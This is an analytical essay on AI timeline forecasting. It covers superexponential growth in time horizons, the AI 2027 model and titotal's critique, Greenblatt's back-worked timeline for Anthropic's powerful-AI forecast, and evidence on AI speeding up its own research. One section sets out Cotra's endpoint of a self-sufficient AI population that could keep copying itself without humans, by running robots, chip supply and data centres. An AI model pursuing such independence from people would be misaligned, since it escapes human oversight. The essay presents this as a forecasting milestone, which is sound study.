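All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be slightly more confident. He had guessed the parameters without working out what dates they implied. But the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts would be, because the same few people chose the inputs to every method, and they acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. In the full model, the methods also share a projection of effective compute.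 Each method sets how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires, and the projection determines when that amount is reached. If the projection is too fast, all three dates are too early.

### Growth faster than exponential

So far the time horizon's doubling time has stayed constant. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect doublings to get easier as the horizon gets longer, even before AI speeds up research. Forecasters call this *superexponential* growth. If it is strong enough, the horizon becomes infinite on a particular date.

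An AI can have an infinite time horizon if it gets better at handling its own mistakes as it works. Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of making a fatal error in each month of work. Its chance of finishing is 51% for a three-month task and 41% for a four-month task, so its 50% time horizon is a little over three months. Now suppose it gets better at catching errors during a project, because it has built tests and knows the code, and the monthly risk halves each time: 20%, then 10%, then 5%, and so on. Its chance of finishing levels off at about 65% no matter how long the task is, so it has no finite 50% horizon.

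Kokotajlo's toy model shows how an AI's horizon could become infinite. People and AI both make more progress the longer they work. The AI starts ahead because it knows more, but people progress faster. Suppose the AI starts 10 points ahead and people gain 5 points an hour. If the AI gains 4 points an hour, people catch up after 10 hours, which is the AI's horizon. At 4.5 points an hour, they catch up after 20 hours, and at 4.75, after 40. At 5, they never catch up, so the horizon is infinite. Each doubling of the horizon takes half as much improvement in the AI's hourly gain as the previous one.

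Lifland made a less formal argument on the AXRP podcast. An AI that can do a 100-year task can already plan and correct itself over long periods, so it needs few new skills to do a 500-year task, whereas going from one-minute to five-minute tasks may require learning many different skills.

Some evidence supports the idea that recovering from mistakes matters. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes software tasks on which an AI can keep testing and revising its work, so a bad decision usually isn't fatal. Its author thinks that 50% horizons on such tasks are already growing superexponentially. But on these tasks the AI can find out that it has made a mistake, which isn't true of much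 of an engineer's work.

One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog, a physicist, objected that any real system is finite. Chess engines are far better than people, but they don't solve infinitely long puzzles. He expected horizons to keep growing exponentially past 100 and then 1,000 years, and AI to become superhuman long before that. Another reader replied that no field mouse could ever do some things that people do in an afternoon, so a person's horizon in mouse-hours is already infinite. This seems right, but METR can't time people on tasks that no person can finish. Kokotajlo accepted that a forecaster could reasonably keep the exponential and set a lower threshold for the Automated Coder.

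METR's definition also makes an infinite horizon harder to reach. METR measures how often an AI succeeds without comparing this to how often people succeed, even though people also fail more often on longer tasks. An AI could therefore outperform everyone at every task length and still succeed less than 50% of the time at some length. Lifland prefers a definition that assumes a person will always finish eventually and requires the AI to be at least as efficient.

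His theory predicts that as AI gets better at long tasks, the curve of success against task length will become flatter, which would show up as a lower β in METR's formula. He told AXRP that this may not be happening yet. In December 2025, Kokotajlo did not take the speedup since 2024 as the start of superexponential growth. Other benchmarks had sped up too, including ones where nobody expects an infinite score, and the growth of reinforcement learning could explain all of these speedups.

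The arithmetic shows why the argument matters so much. If the current doubling takes T months and each later one takes a fraction r of the time before it, then n doublings take

T × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

months. However large n gets, the total never exceeds T / (1 − r). With T at 4 months and each doubling 10% shorter than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. If each is 5% shorter, it takes 80 months, and if each is 1% shorter, more than 33 years. METR's data can't settle which of these is right. The confidence interval for its doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, easily wide enough to hide a change of a few per cent per doubling. Yet Kwa found that the corresponding parameter alone could move the AI Futures Model's date for an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

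### The AI 2027 timelines model

The timelines model published with AI 2027 in April 2025 shows how this assumption affects a forecast. It predicted when a *superhuman coder* would arrive. This is a stronger version of the Automated Coder that could match a company's whole coding staff if every person were copied 30 times and worked 30 times faster. The model started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland assigned 45% probability to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth and 10% to slower growth. In the superexponential case, each doubling took 10% less time than the last, so the horizon became infinite after 45 months.

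Lifland thought a superhuman coder needed a horizon of 10 years, while his colleague Nikola Jurkovic thought 1.5 months was enough. Leaving aside any speedup from AI doing research, this disagreement affects the two curves' forecasts very differently.

| Required 80% horizon | Steady doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |

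Their disagreement about the threshold shifts the forecast date by 28 months if growth is exponential, but by only 8 months if it is superexponential. With superexponential growth, even a large error in the threshold can have little effect on the date.

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the computational physicist who writes as titotal mainly objects that the date at which the model's curve reaches infinity depends only on the doubling time and the rate at which it shrinks. Even if an AI started with a horizon of a nanosecond and the threshold were a trillion years, the curve would reach the threshold before the end of 2029. A Reddit user had tried something similar in the project's own simulation, lowering the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. That puts the threshold about 36 doublings further away, which at 4.5 months each should add more than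 13 years. The simulation's most likely date was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

The forecasters had chosen the 10% without giving it an uncertainty range. titotal then fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable parameters. Both curves matched the 11 data points about equally well, but one reached an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal argued that with so few points, nobody should fit anything more elaborate than METR's plain exponential.

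titotal also found that the model gave AI too large a role in speeding up research. Run backwards, it implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, but Jurkovic's own estimate of the speedup from AI tools was 3 to 30%. Because this feedback applied to every version of the model, even the "exponential" version grew faster than exponentially. And a widely shared graph, which people had taken for the model's prediction, didn't come from the model.

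Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty, admitted that the graph was misleading and withdrew one of their arguments for superexponential growth, but they kept their approach. They replied that they would have liked to base more of the model on data, but that this wasn't yet feasible for every highly relevant factor, and that it was important to make a best guess about each one. They found titotal's gentler curve less plausible than their own. They also said that even without superexponential growth in time horizons, the rest of the model gave a more than 10% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027.

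Both sides have a point, but titotal's criticism of the model has held up well. Lifland later told AXRP that he had set the shrinkage at 10% because it seemed roughly reasonable. The team also found that it had wrongly assumed that if AI doubles the speed of research, software improves twice as fast indefinitely. In fact, researchers use up the easier ideas first, so each further improvement takes more work. When the AI Futures Project rebuilt the model in December 2025, the date for a superhuman coder at Lifland's median settings moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from giving AI a smaller effect on research before the superhuman coder arrives.

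Removing superexponential growth from the old model moves its date only from January 2027 to September 2028, so the early forecast did not depend solely on the curve. titotal's critique shows that the model gave little reason to believe in 2027 beyond the judgement of the people who chose its settings, but it does not show that an early date was wrong. Lifland more or less agrees, and told AXRP that forecasts will depend on intuition until forecasters find a trend that more of them would extend in the same way.

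### Correcting for limits on computing power

AI improves because companies use more computation and better algorithms, so a doubling time in months holds only while computation grows and algorithms improve at their usual rates. A more careful method is to estimate how much effective compute each doubling takes and then project the growth of effective compute separately.

This method is older than the time horizon. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 *biological anchors* report estimated how much computation it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain, and then when effective compute would reach that amount. Her median estimate for transformative AI, meaning AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution, was 2050.

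Tom Davidson's *Full Takeoff Model* kept the brain-based threshold and added AI R&D feedback, which gave a date of 2040. Computation and algorithms then both improved faster than the model's assumptions. With updated figures, the same model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a similar model from Epoch AI, gives 2034. The AI Futures Model keeps effective compute but drops the brain-based threshold, on the view that extending AI's results on benchmarks is now better evidence of how much computation an endpoint requires.

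The correction matters much more if software progress slows along with the growth of computation. Kwa assumes that computation grows by a factor of 2.6 a year until 2029, and he puts the growth of software efficiency at fivefold a year in January 2026. Together they multiply effective compute by 13 each year. If time horizons double every 4 months at that rate, each doubling requires 2.35 times as much effective compute. From 2030, Kwa slows the growth of computation to a factor of 2 a year, and then gradually to 1.25 by 2058. At a factor of 2, with software efficiency still growing fivefold a year, a doubling takes about four and a half months, only slightly longer than before. But researchers need computation for experiments too, so software progress would probably slow as well. If software efficiency grew only twofold a year while computation grew by a factor of 1.25, a doubling would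 take 11 months.

The correction therefore has little effect on the date of a threshold that the trend would reach in 2028, but a large effect on one that it would reach in the mid-2030s. When progress falls behind an early forecast, the remaining doublings also happen later, when each takes longer. In the December 2025 revision, slower projected growth in computation and staff added about a year to the date for a superhuman coder. Accounting for the computation that experiments need added about another year.

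Kwa built his own model to find out how much of the forecast holds without the disputed parts. It has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It leaves out time horizons and superexponential growth but includes the slowdown in computation. The fraction of AI research that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve in effective compute, starting between 25% and 50% in January 2026. In the median simulation, this fraction passes 99% in 2032. To get a date after 2036, Kwa had to assume both that automation responds slowly to better AI and that research has steeply diminishing returns. He concluded that any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it.

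That is a strong conclusion for a model that took about 15 hours to build and write up, and whose inputs Kwa calls "basically educated guesses". The model can still give a date in the early 2030s without superexponential growth, so short forecasts don't depend entirely on an arbitrary curve, but this doesn't show that the guesses are right. Kwa would have liked to test the model on earlier years, but AI did so little AI research before 2025 that there is almost no data to use.

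## Working back from the endpoint to the milestones it requires

Working back from a forecast means starting at the endpoint on its forecast date and asking what must already have happened a few months earlier, then a few months before that. This method doesn't require extending a trend from the present, so it works even when the forecaster hasn't said which trend the forecast rests on, as Anthropic hadn't in 2025. In November of that year, Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's analysis of Anthropic's forecast, used this method to draw up a timeline that ends with powerful AI in March 2027. Anthropic had published nothing like it, so Greenblatt had to guess what someone who believed the forecast should expect to see in 2026.

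### Anthropic's wording

Anthropic has stated its forecast with varying confidence. In October 2024, Amodei wrote in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In March 2025, Anthropic cited that essay on its website for a stronger claim: "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The web page summarised a formal submission to the White House, in which Anthropic (2025) wrote only that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". But Anthropic also wrote in the submission, without hedging, that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. Greenblatt took that sentence to mean a probability of perhaps 80% by then, and so probably a fairly high one by mid-2027, though he thought it could be consistent with only 25% by early 2027.

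Later statements are closer to the weaker version. In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, or considerably further out. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) called it likely if AI's scaling laws, the regular gains from more computing power, hold "for only a year or two longer". Neither essay withdraws the original date, but one to two years from January ends between early 2027 and early 2028, while the same period from June ends between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

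Forecasts also differ within Anthropic. Greenblatt knew of nobody there except Amodei and co-founder Jack Clark who expected powerful AI so soon. Tao Lin, a researcher at the company, later gave the end of 2027 as his personal date for AI that matches the best human experts in almost every field, according to The Free Press Journal's *'All Humans Will Be Permanently Unemployable'*.

These differences matter because a claim that something "could" happen by a date is consistent with almost any events in 2026. Greenblatt worked back from the "we expect" version because only that version implies milestones that could be missed.

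Two of Anthropic's own statements cover the time in between, but neither is enough to work out how useful AI should be to its engineers by, say, June 2026. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months and perhaps essentially all of it within twelve. The White House submission projected that training a single leading model would take about five gigawatts of power by 2027.

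### Fixing the endpoint and the deadline

Greenblatt restated powerful AI as a system able to do virtually all AI research, remote scientific work and remote office work. He added limits that make this definition easier to check. The AI must advance AI research at least as fast as human staff would with the same data and computation. It must be able to take over the remote scientific work of any one company in most fields, but it need not do so for all companies at once, since there wouldn't be enough chips. He guessed that there would be enough chips to do more than a quarter of the office work that Americans can do remotely.

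AI research is the easiest of the three to judge, at least for people who work at AI companies. The other two could take longer, because the AI first needs the background knowledge each job requires. A company might also keep its best system secret, though Greenblatt expected strong public evidence soon afterwards. He read "early 2027" as the first four months of the year but was willing to allow six, so he set the deadline at 1 July.

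He then assumed that progress would be reasonably smooth. Without that assumption, he could not have worked back to earlier milestones, because a forecast of a sudden breakthrough in January 2027 is consistent with AI doing very little in 2026.

### Compressing AI 2027

Reaching powerful AI by March 2027 almost certainly requires AI to speed up AI R&D, so Greenblatt used the trajectory in the AI 2027 scenario, which already includes this feedback. He placed powerful AI halfway between two of the scenario's stages, an AI that can do all AI research and an AI that can do any remote job. The scenario reaches that halfway point in September 2027, six months too late.

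The real world was also behind. Greenblatt judged that the AI of October 2025 resembled the scenario's AI of June 2025, four months earlier. From June 2025 to September 2027 is 27 months in the scenario, and reality had to cover the same ground with ten months less:

(27 − 4 − 6) / 27 = 17/27 ≈ 0.63

October 2025 to March 2027 is 17 months, so everything in the scenario has to happen in about 60% of the original time. AI 2027 places its superhuman coder six months before the halfway point. At 60%, that gap shrinks to about three and a half months, which puts the full automation of engineering around December 2026.

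The calculation gives only that date. Greenblatt filled in the earlier months by working backwards, assuming that progress speeds up over time, and he admits he was "a bit opinionated" about the numbers. The speed-ups in the table are for research engineers. A 5x speed-up means AI is worth as much to the company as having all of them work five times faster, including in meetings. The task lengths are for ordinary engineering work inside the company that AI completes successfully half the time, measured by how long a competent engineer new to the task would need.

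| Date | Speed-up in the reconstructed timeline | Task length in the reconstructed timeline | What Greenblatt himself expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3x | 1.5 hours | below 1.3x, and slightly under 1.5 hours |
| March 2026 | 1.8x | one day | about 3 hours |
| June 2026 | almost 3x | two weeks | about 4 hours |
| September 2026 | about 5x | many months | 5 to 6 hours |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all the engineering | virtually any task | 1.75x, and nearly a day |

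The last column's values for March, June and September are interpolations. They assume steady doubling from 1.5 hours to an eight-hour day.

Greenblatt also described what each stage would look like. By March 2026, engineers write very little code by hand and mostly manage AIs. In June, AIs can usually write the software to run a large model efficiently on a kind of chip it wasn't built for. By September, AIs do a junior research engineer's job with a little management, and can generally tell when they have failed. In October or November, they can rewrite the compiler for the programming language Rust from scratch in another language. In February 2027, they do all AI research, and a month later powerful AI exists.

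In the table, task lengths grow from 1.5 hours to a day by March, which takes 2.4 doublings in five months, or about two months each. Growing from a day to two weeks by June takes another 3.3 doublings in three months, or less than a month each. METR's fits range from about three months per doubling to six and a half. The timeline therefore starts faster than the fastest of these fits, and by spring it is more than three times as fast. If task lengths had instead doubled every 89 days from October 2025, they would have reached about 41 hours by December 2026, which is about a working week and far short of all of research engineering.

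The table describes something like a median path. A forecaster who gives powerful AI a 50% chance by early 2027 must put some of that probability before March. Greenblatt thought more than 25% should fall before October 2026, and on those paths every milestone comes sooner. Other paths are slower. If powerful AI arrives in June 2027, just inside his deadline, the same arithmetic gives a compression to 74% and moves the automation of engineering to early 2027. Missing one row of the table by a month or two would therefore be only weak evidence against the forecast.

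### Why Greenblatt gave it 6%

Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, including some deference to people who expected it. His main reason was that the trend in METR's data implied a time horizon of about 16 hours by the end of 2026, which he halved to estimate the equivalent for ordinary work at an AI company. The reconstructed timeline requires those eight hours in March of that year. He also expected models to take another year or more to get nearly everything right on the standard tests of AI software engineering, which are much easier than an engineer's job.

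He had further reasons to think that even the trend would put full automation too early. METR compares AI with good engineers, but full automation requires AI to beat the best engineers at their hardest tasks. In his experience, AI often takes more than a year to get from beating decent professionals to beating all of them. He also expected *last-mile problems*, because full automation needs many skills that are hard to train and that few medium-sized tasks require. AI could therefore do almost all engineering work for quite a while before it could do all of it.

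AI would speed up its own development in the meantime, but Greenblatt didn't expect this to close the gap quickly. Making engineers ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only about 70%, since progress also depends on other things. Once AI had taken over engineering, powerful AI could still be one to four years away.

Two of his other estimates help explain the 6%. He gave a 15% chance that AI would make engineers more than ten times faster by the end of 2026. The timeline's version of full automation, with AI working much faster than people and at greater scale, would mean at least that large a speedup, so it can't be more than 15% likely by then. He also thought that even if engineering were fully automated by then, powerful AI by early 2027 would be less likely than not. Together, these estimates put the chance of reaching powerful AI this way below 7.5%. The possibility that engineering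 is automated only in early 2027 would add only a little, since it would leave hardly any time for the remaining steps.

A breakthrough could make progress faster than the trend, and Greenblatt thought powerful AI this soon would probably need one. He estimated that breakthroughs large enough to bend the trend in software engineering happen about once a decade. At that rate, the chance of one in the 16 months to March 2027 is about 12%, and it would have to come early enough for companies to use it.

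He rejected some other ways to beat the trend, including the superexponential growth that Kokotajlo and Lifland expect. For engineering to be fully automated by the end of 2026, nearly all of the acceleration would have to happen within the next two doublings. A curve can do this and still fit the old data, but only if its parameters are chosen for that purpose.

He found it harder to dismiss the argument that another eighteen months of similar progress might be enough. Eighteen months earlier, AI could barely do software engineering on its own. He considered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in mid-2024, the first model that could do it even a bit, and by late 2025 several were decent at it. On this view, the time horizon is a dubious abstraction, every particular benchmark will be saturated in a year or two, and companies haven't yet tried very hard to train AI for long tasks but will succeed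 quickly once they do.

Greenblatt partly agreed, since METR's trend had only a short record of predicting progress and people may have noticed it only because it happened to look so regular. He therefore put the probability of a tenfold speed-up as high as 15%. The argument is a good reason to think the trend could be wrong, but a much weaker reason to think it is wrong by the required amount, because an improvement from useless to decent in eighteen months doesn't show how far decent is from complete. By spring 2026, however, he thought progress was faster than he had expected.

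### Which milestones are required

A timeline like this mixes events that have to happen with events that only help the reader picture it. An event has to happen if the endpoint could not arrive on time without it.

The definition of powerful AI includes doing virtually all AI research, so it also requires AI that can do all research engineering, which is part of that research. The definition fixes the order of these milestones but not the time between them, so AI could in principle master engineering and the rest of AI research in the same week. The lead of three and a half months comes from AI 2027's estimate of how fast automated research would go. Someone who expected it to go faster could still be waiting for the engineering milestone in January.

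The fivefold speed-up in September is less certain to be required. Smooth progress requires AI capable of producing that speed-up, but a company might not get it if it is slow to reorganise around its AIs or prefers to sell the computing power to customers. The five gigawatts in Anthropic's submission are even less certain to be required. Amodei describes powerful AI as including millions of copies, which need a great many chips, but better algorithms could do the same work with fewer.

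The Rust compiler is only an illustration. Powerful AI could write one, but nobody has to ask it to. Success also wouldn't mean that the endpoint is close, because a compiler is easy to check against an existing one. By March 2026 Redwood Research had already seen AI complete easily checked projects that would take people months or years, while messier work lagged behind. To avoid milestones that have unexpectedly easy solutions, Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* recommends real tasks with economic consequences. Greenblatt partly does this in his footnotes. His example for June names a particular model and chip, and a footnote restates it as the ability to get any new model with an unfamiliar design to run well within a company's existing code.

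If a forecast includes several routes to the endpoint, missing a milestone that only some of them require lowers the forecast without ruling the endpoint out. Suppose someone gives powerful AI by March 2027 a 50% chance, with 40 points coming from smooth progress and 10 from a breakthrough in the autumn of 2026. Smooth progress requires engineers to be about three times faster by June, but the autumn breakthrough doesn't. If June passes without that speed-up, the 40 points are removed, leaving the 10 for the breakthrough and the 50 for powerful AI not arriving on time, assuming the speed-up would have been missing in all of those cases too. The forecast falls to 10/60, or about 17%, whereas it would have fallen to zero if smooth progress were the only route.

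This is awkward for Greenblatt's timeline, because he thought the forecast was most likely to come true through a breakthrough. His milestones test the forecast and the assumption of smooth progress together, so if they are missed, someone could keep the forecast by dropping the assumption. His partial answer was that large breakthroughs usually take a while to exploit, as researchers work out how to use them and collect the data they need, so their effects tend to be spread out. Most of the same milestones should still appear, but later and closer together.

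A timeline is less probable than its endpoint, even if every step is plausible, because powerful AI could arrive by March 2027 in many ways and the table describes only one. If each of five milestones has an 80% chance of happening on schedule, given that the endpoint and the earlier milestones do, the chance of all five given the endpoint is 0.8^5, or 33%. Multiplying that by Greenblatt's 6% for the endpoint gives about 2% for the whole timeline. People often find detailed scenarios more believable because they are easier to imagine.

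A single required milestone must be at least as probable as the endpoint, because it happens whenever the endpoint does and may happen without it. Someone who gives powerful AI a 50% chance by March 2027 must also give at least a 50% chance to AI that can do virtually all AI research by then. A forecaster who doubts that the milestone is that likely should lower their probability for powerful AI.

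### Cotra's self-sufficient AI

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra worked back from a different endpoint, a self-sufficient AI population that could keep copying itself if every human died. In Planned Obsolescence, she went through what people now do to keep AI running. AIs would have to control robots that maintain power stations and the buildings that house the chips. To grow, they would also have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new data centres. Eventually they would run short of particular materials and need new science to replace them.

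Most of this list is physical, and hardly any of it appears in Greenblatt's timeline. The two endpoints are different, and powerful AI could exist while people still repair every power line. Cotra's endpoint also depends on deployment. If AIs were capable of running the whole industry but humans still did the physical work, the AI population wouldn't be self-sufficient. Cotra counts this dependence on deployment as an advantage. She expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own operations within a couple of years, at most, of being able to, and thinks that anyone who disagrees has a real disagreement with her about the future.

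She thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. In Asterisk's discussion *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she calls it "a pretty late milestone" and suggests deriving earlier ones by weakening it. One could ask how many people an AI population needs to keep it going, and whether those people must be experts or could just follow the AIs' instructions.

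Milestones made by weakening the endpoint must be met on any route to it. An AI population that needs no people also meets the milestone of needing fewer than a thousand, whatever breakthrough produced it. The milestones in Greenblatt's table aren't guaranteed to be met on every route, but they have dates. Cotra's weaker milestones have no dates until someone estimates how quickly the number of people the AIs need will fall.

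According to Planned Obsolescence, Cotra's predictions for 2026 gave a 10% chance to nearly full automation of AI research by the end of the year, 5% to AI that outperforms top human experts and 2.5% to self-sufficient AI. The more demanding milestones rightly get lower probabilities. Her 5% is close to Greenblatt's 6% for powerful AI a few months later, but the two estimates aren't independent, because she had commented on a draft of his post. By March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were "much too conservative".

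Self-sufficiency would be hard to confirm because nobody is going to remove the humans to test it. Cotra expects a period in which AIs do most of the research and robots do much of the physical work, while people still do odd jobs throughout the industry and nobody knows how replaceable those people are.

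## Checking whether AI is speeding up AI research

The earliest forecasts can come true only if AI progress speeds up a lot, because the measured trend is too slow. In July 2026 the best models often completed tasks of 12 to 24 hours. At one doubling every four months, time horizons would take about 30 months to grow from 12 hours to a year of an engineer's work. Reaching that by March 2027 would require growth nearly four times as fast, or just over three times as fast starting from 24 hours. Companies can't build data centres or hire experts that much faster at such short notice, so most of the extra speed would have to come from AI doing AI research. A forecast for 2035 depends much less on such a speed-up.

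In AI R&D feedback, AI makes coding faster, which speeds up research and so makes models improve sooner. For the process to keep accelerating on its own, the better models must speed up research enough to produce the next improvement at least as quickly. Most published evidence is about coding.

### Why a gain shrinks along the chain

Greenblatt estimated for Redwood Research that making engineers ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, shows how such a large gain can have such a small effect. If a fraction p of a process gets s times faster, and its steps run one after another, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

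1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

With s = 10 and an overall speed-up of 1.7x, p is about 0.46. So Greenblatt's estimate is what we would get if engineering took up about 46% of the time needed to improve AI. The other 54% would take as long as before, so even infinitely fast engineers would speed up progress by only about 1.85x.

Greenblatt didn't derive his figure this way, and AI research doesn't run strictly in series. Faster engineers can prepare the next experiment while the last one runs, or rewrite it to need fewer chips. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he uses a formula that lets people partly make up for a shortage of computation:

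speed of algorithmic research = L^0.55 × C^0.45

L is how many times faster everyone at the company works, and C is how many times more computation they have for experiments. If both double, research goes twice as fast. If staff work four times faster with the same chips, research goes only about 2.1 times as fast. Greenblatt also attributes about a third of AI progress to larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect. The overall speed-up is therefore two thirds of the research speed-up plus one third, or about 1.75x in the second case.

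| Speed-up of all staff | Speed-up of algorithmic research | Speed-up of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55x | 1.3x | 1.2x |
| 4x | 2.1x | 1.75x |
| 5.3x | 2.5x | 2x |
| 10x | 3.5x | 2.7x |
| 19x | 5.0x | 3.7x |
| 40x | 7.6x | 5.4x |

The 10x row gives more than Greenblatt's earlier 70% mainly because in it everyone works faster, including the researchers who decide which experiments to run. The 19x row matches the nearly fourfold pace at which time horizons would need to grow to get from 12 hours to a work-year by March 2027.

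The exponents are guesses, and Greenblatt also finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour. With those values, a fourfold speed-up of staff would speed up AI progress by 1.3x or 2.1x. Anthropic appears to put the exponent on labour lower still. When it released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it estimated that doubling the pace of AI progress would take about ten times the uplift it observed, or around 40x, since its staff had reported 4x. For a 40x speed-up to only double progress in Greenblatt's formula, the exponent on labour would have to be about 0.25, which makes computation three times as important as people. Wiblin also infers from Anthropic's report that the company considers computation much more important than labour. Greenblatt suggests another explanation, that the staff survey is so imprecise that a reported 40x would correspond to a much smaller real speed-up.

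Computation matters this much because researchers have to train models to find out whether an idea works. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computation in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. Interviewers for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five researchers from leading AI companies to imagine every employee replaced by 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times faster. This would multiply the amount of thinking by 900, but the interviewers concluded that a shortage of computation for experiments would probably still hold back progress.

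Research judgement, often called "taste", affects how much a company learns from the computation it has. If a company has a hundred ideas but only enough chips for ten experiments, choosing the right ten matters more than writing the code quickly. An AI with better judgement than the best researchers could speed up progress a lot without more chips, while an AI that only writes code would soon have little left to speed up.

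### How much faster engineers work

METR ran the best-controlled test of whether AI speeds up coding in early 2025. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 16 developers did 246 real tasks in projects most of them had worked on for years. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer when they could use it, but afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster.

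AI has improved a great deal since then. A later METR experiment found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x, but METR thinks these figures are too low. Participants had to do some work without AI, so developers who found AI most useful were less likely to volunteer. Neither experiment tested staff at a leading AI company using its best internal models.

Most of the evidence from inside AI companies comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a March 2026 poll of 130 people from the company's research teams. The poll asked how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI, on projects they would have done anyway. The median answer was 4x. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because METR has shown that developers overestimate their own speed-up.

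| Evidence | How the figure was obtained | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| METR, early 2025 | randomised experiment | 0.84x |
| METR, later experiment | experiment with a selection bias | 1.04x to 1.2x |
| METR, 2026 survey of technical workers | self-reported | 1.4x to 2x |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | self-reported | 4x |
| Greenblatt on Anthropic, 2026 | an outsider's guess | 1.55x for all staff, 1.75x for research engineering |

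Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

Redwood Research complains that a claim of "4x" can mean very different things. It could mean that AI is as valuable as having everyone think, type and hold meetings four times faster, or as valuable as having four times as many staff, which helps less. It could also mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. This last measure exaggerates the benefit because people take on jobs that only AI makes worth doing. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes to reduce a class of errors, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic would hardly have spent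 four years of an engineer's time on the fixes, so they were worth less to the company than that time. Anthropic tried to exclude such cases from its poll by asking about projects that people would have done anyway, but nobody outside the company knows how carefully respondents answered.

The disagreement over uplift matters for forecasts. Greenblatt wrote that if he came to believe that AI was truly making all staff four times as fast, his median date for an Automated Coder would move from four years away to about 1.3. Nearly all of that change would come from learning that AI was already closer to automating the job than he had thought, rather than from expecting faster progress afterwards. High uplift therefore supports an early forecast even if it does little to speed up later progress.

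### From faster coding to faster research

Anthropic has good evidence that AI can carry out experiments with a fixed goal. It gives each new Claude model the code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3x in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how much the original code can be improved, so the 52x result does not mean that real training runs would become 52 times faster. The comparison with people is still impressive, but a computer can check every attempt at this task, and AI is best at this kind of work.

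In another, more open-ended test by Anthropic, Claude agents had to find a way for a weaker AI model to supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured how much of the gap they closed between the weaker model's performance and that of the stronger model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, after a combined 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computation. The agents designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method the agents found also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

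To test judgement, Anthropic looked for moments in real research sessions when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude models the session up to that point and asked them what to do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's in 64% of 129 cases. The best model of November 2025 scored 51%. But in another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Pooling the two sets gives Mythos Preview roughly 42%, though nobody knows how often each kind of moment comes up in ordinary research. The results are good evidence that Claude's judgement is improving, but they don't show that it is better than a researcher's.

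Other evidence on research ability is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues report that in the companies' own tests, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but rarely solved complex debugging problems. They also cite Si and colleagues (2025), who found that AI-generated research ideas were rated highly compared with people's, and Trehan and Chopra (2026), who found weaknesses in AI's research taste and execution.

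In autumn 2025 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced a goal of automated AI research by March 2028, but warned that the company "may be quite wrong" about its dates. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached an earlier goal, an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such a system may save researchers a great deal of time, but they still have to choose the tasks.

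Anthropic has already run into one of the limits that Amdahl's law describes. Its engineers now produce so much code that reviewing it has become a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer helps, and Anthropic estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past website failures. Staff also have many more ideas for projects than the company can pursue.

### Whether models are improving faster

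If the earlier effects are large, they should eventually lead to faster growth in capability. Mythos Preview at first looked like an example, because it showed about six months of progress in three months on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. But Anthropic attributed the gains to human research and said it couldn't publish the details.

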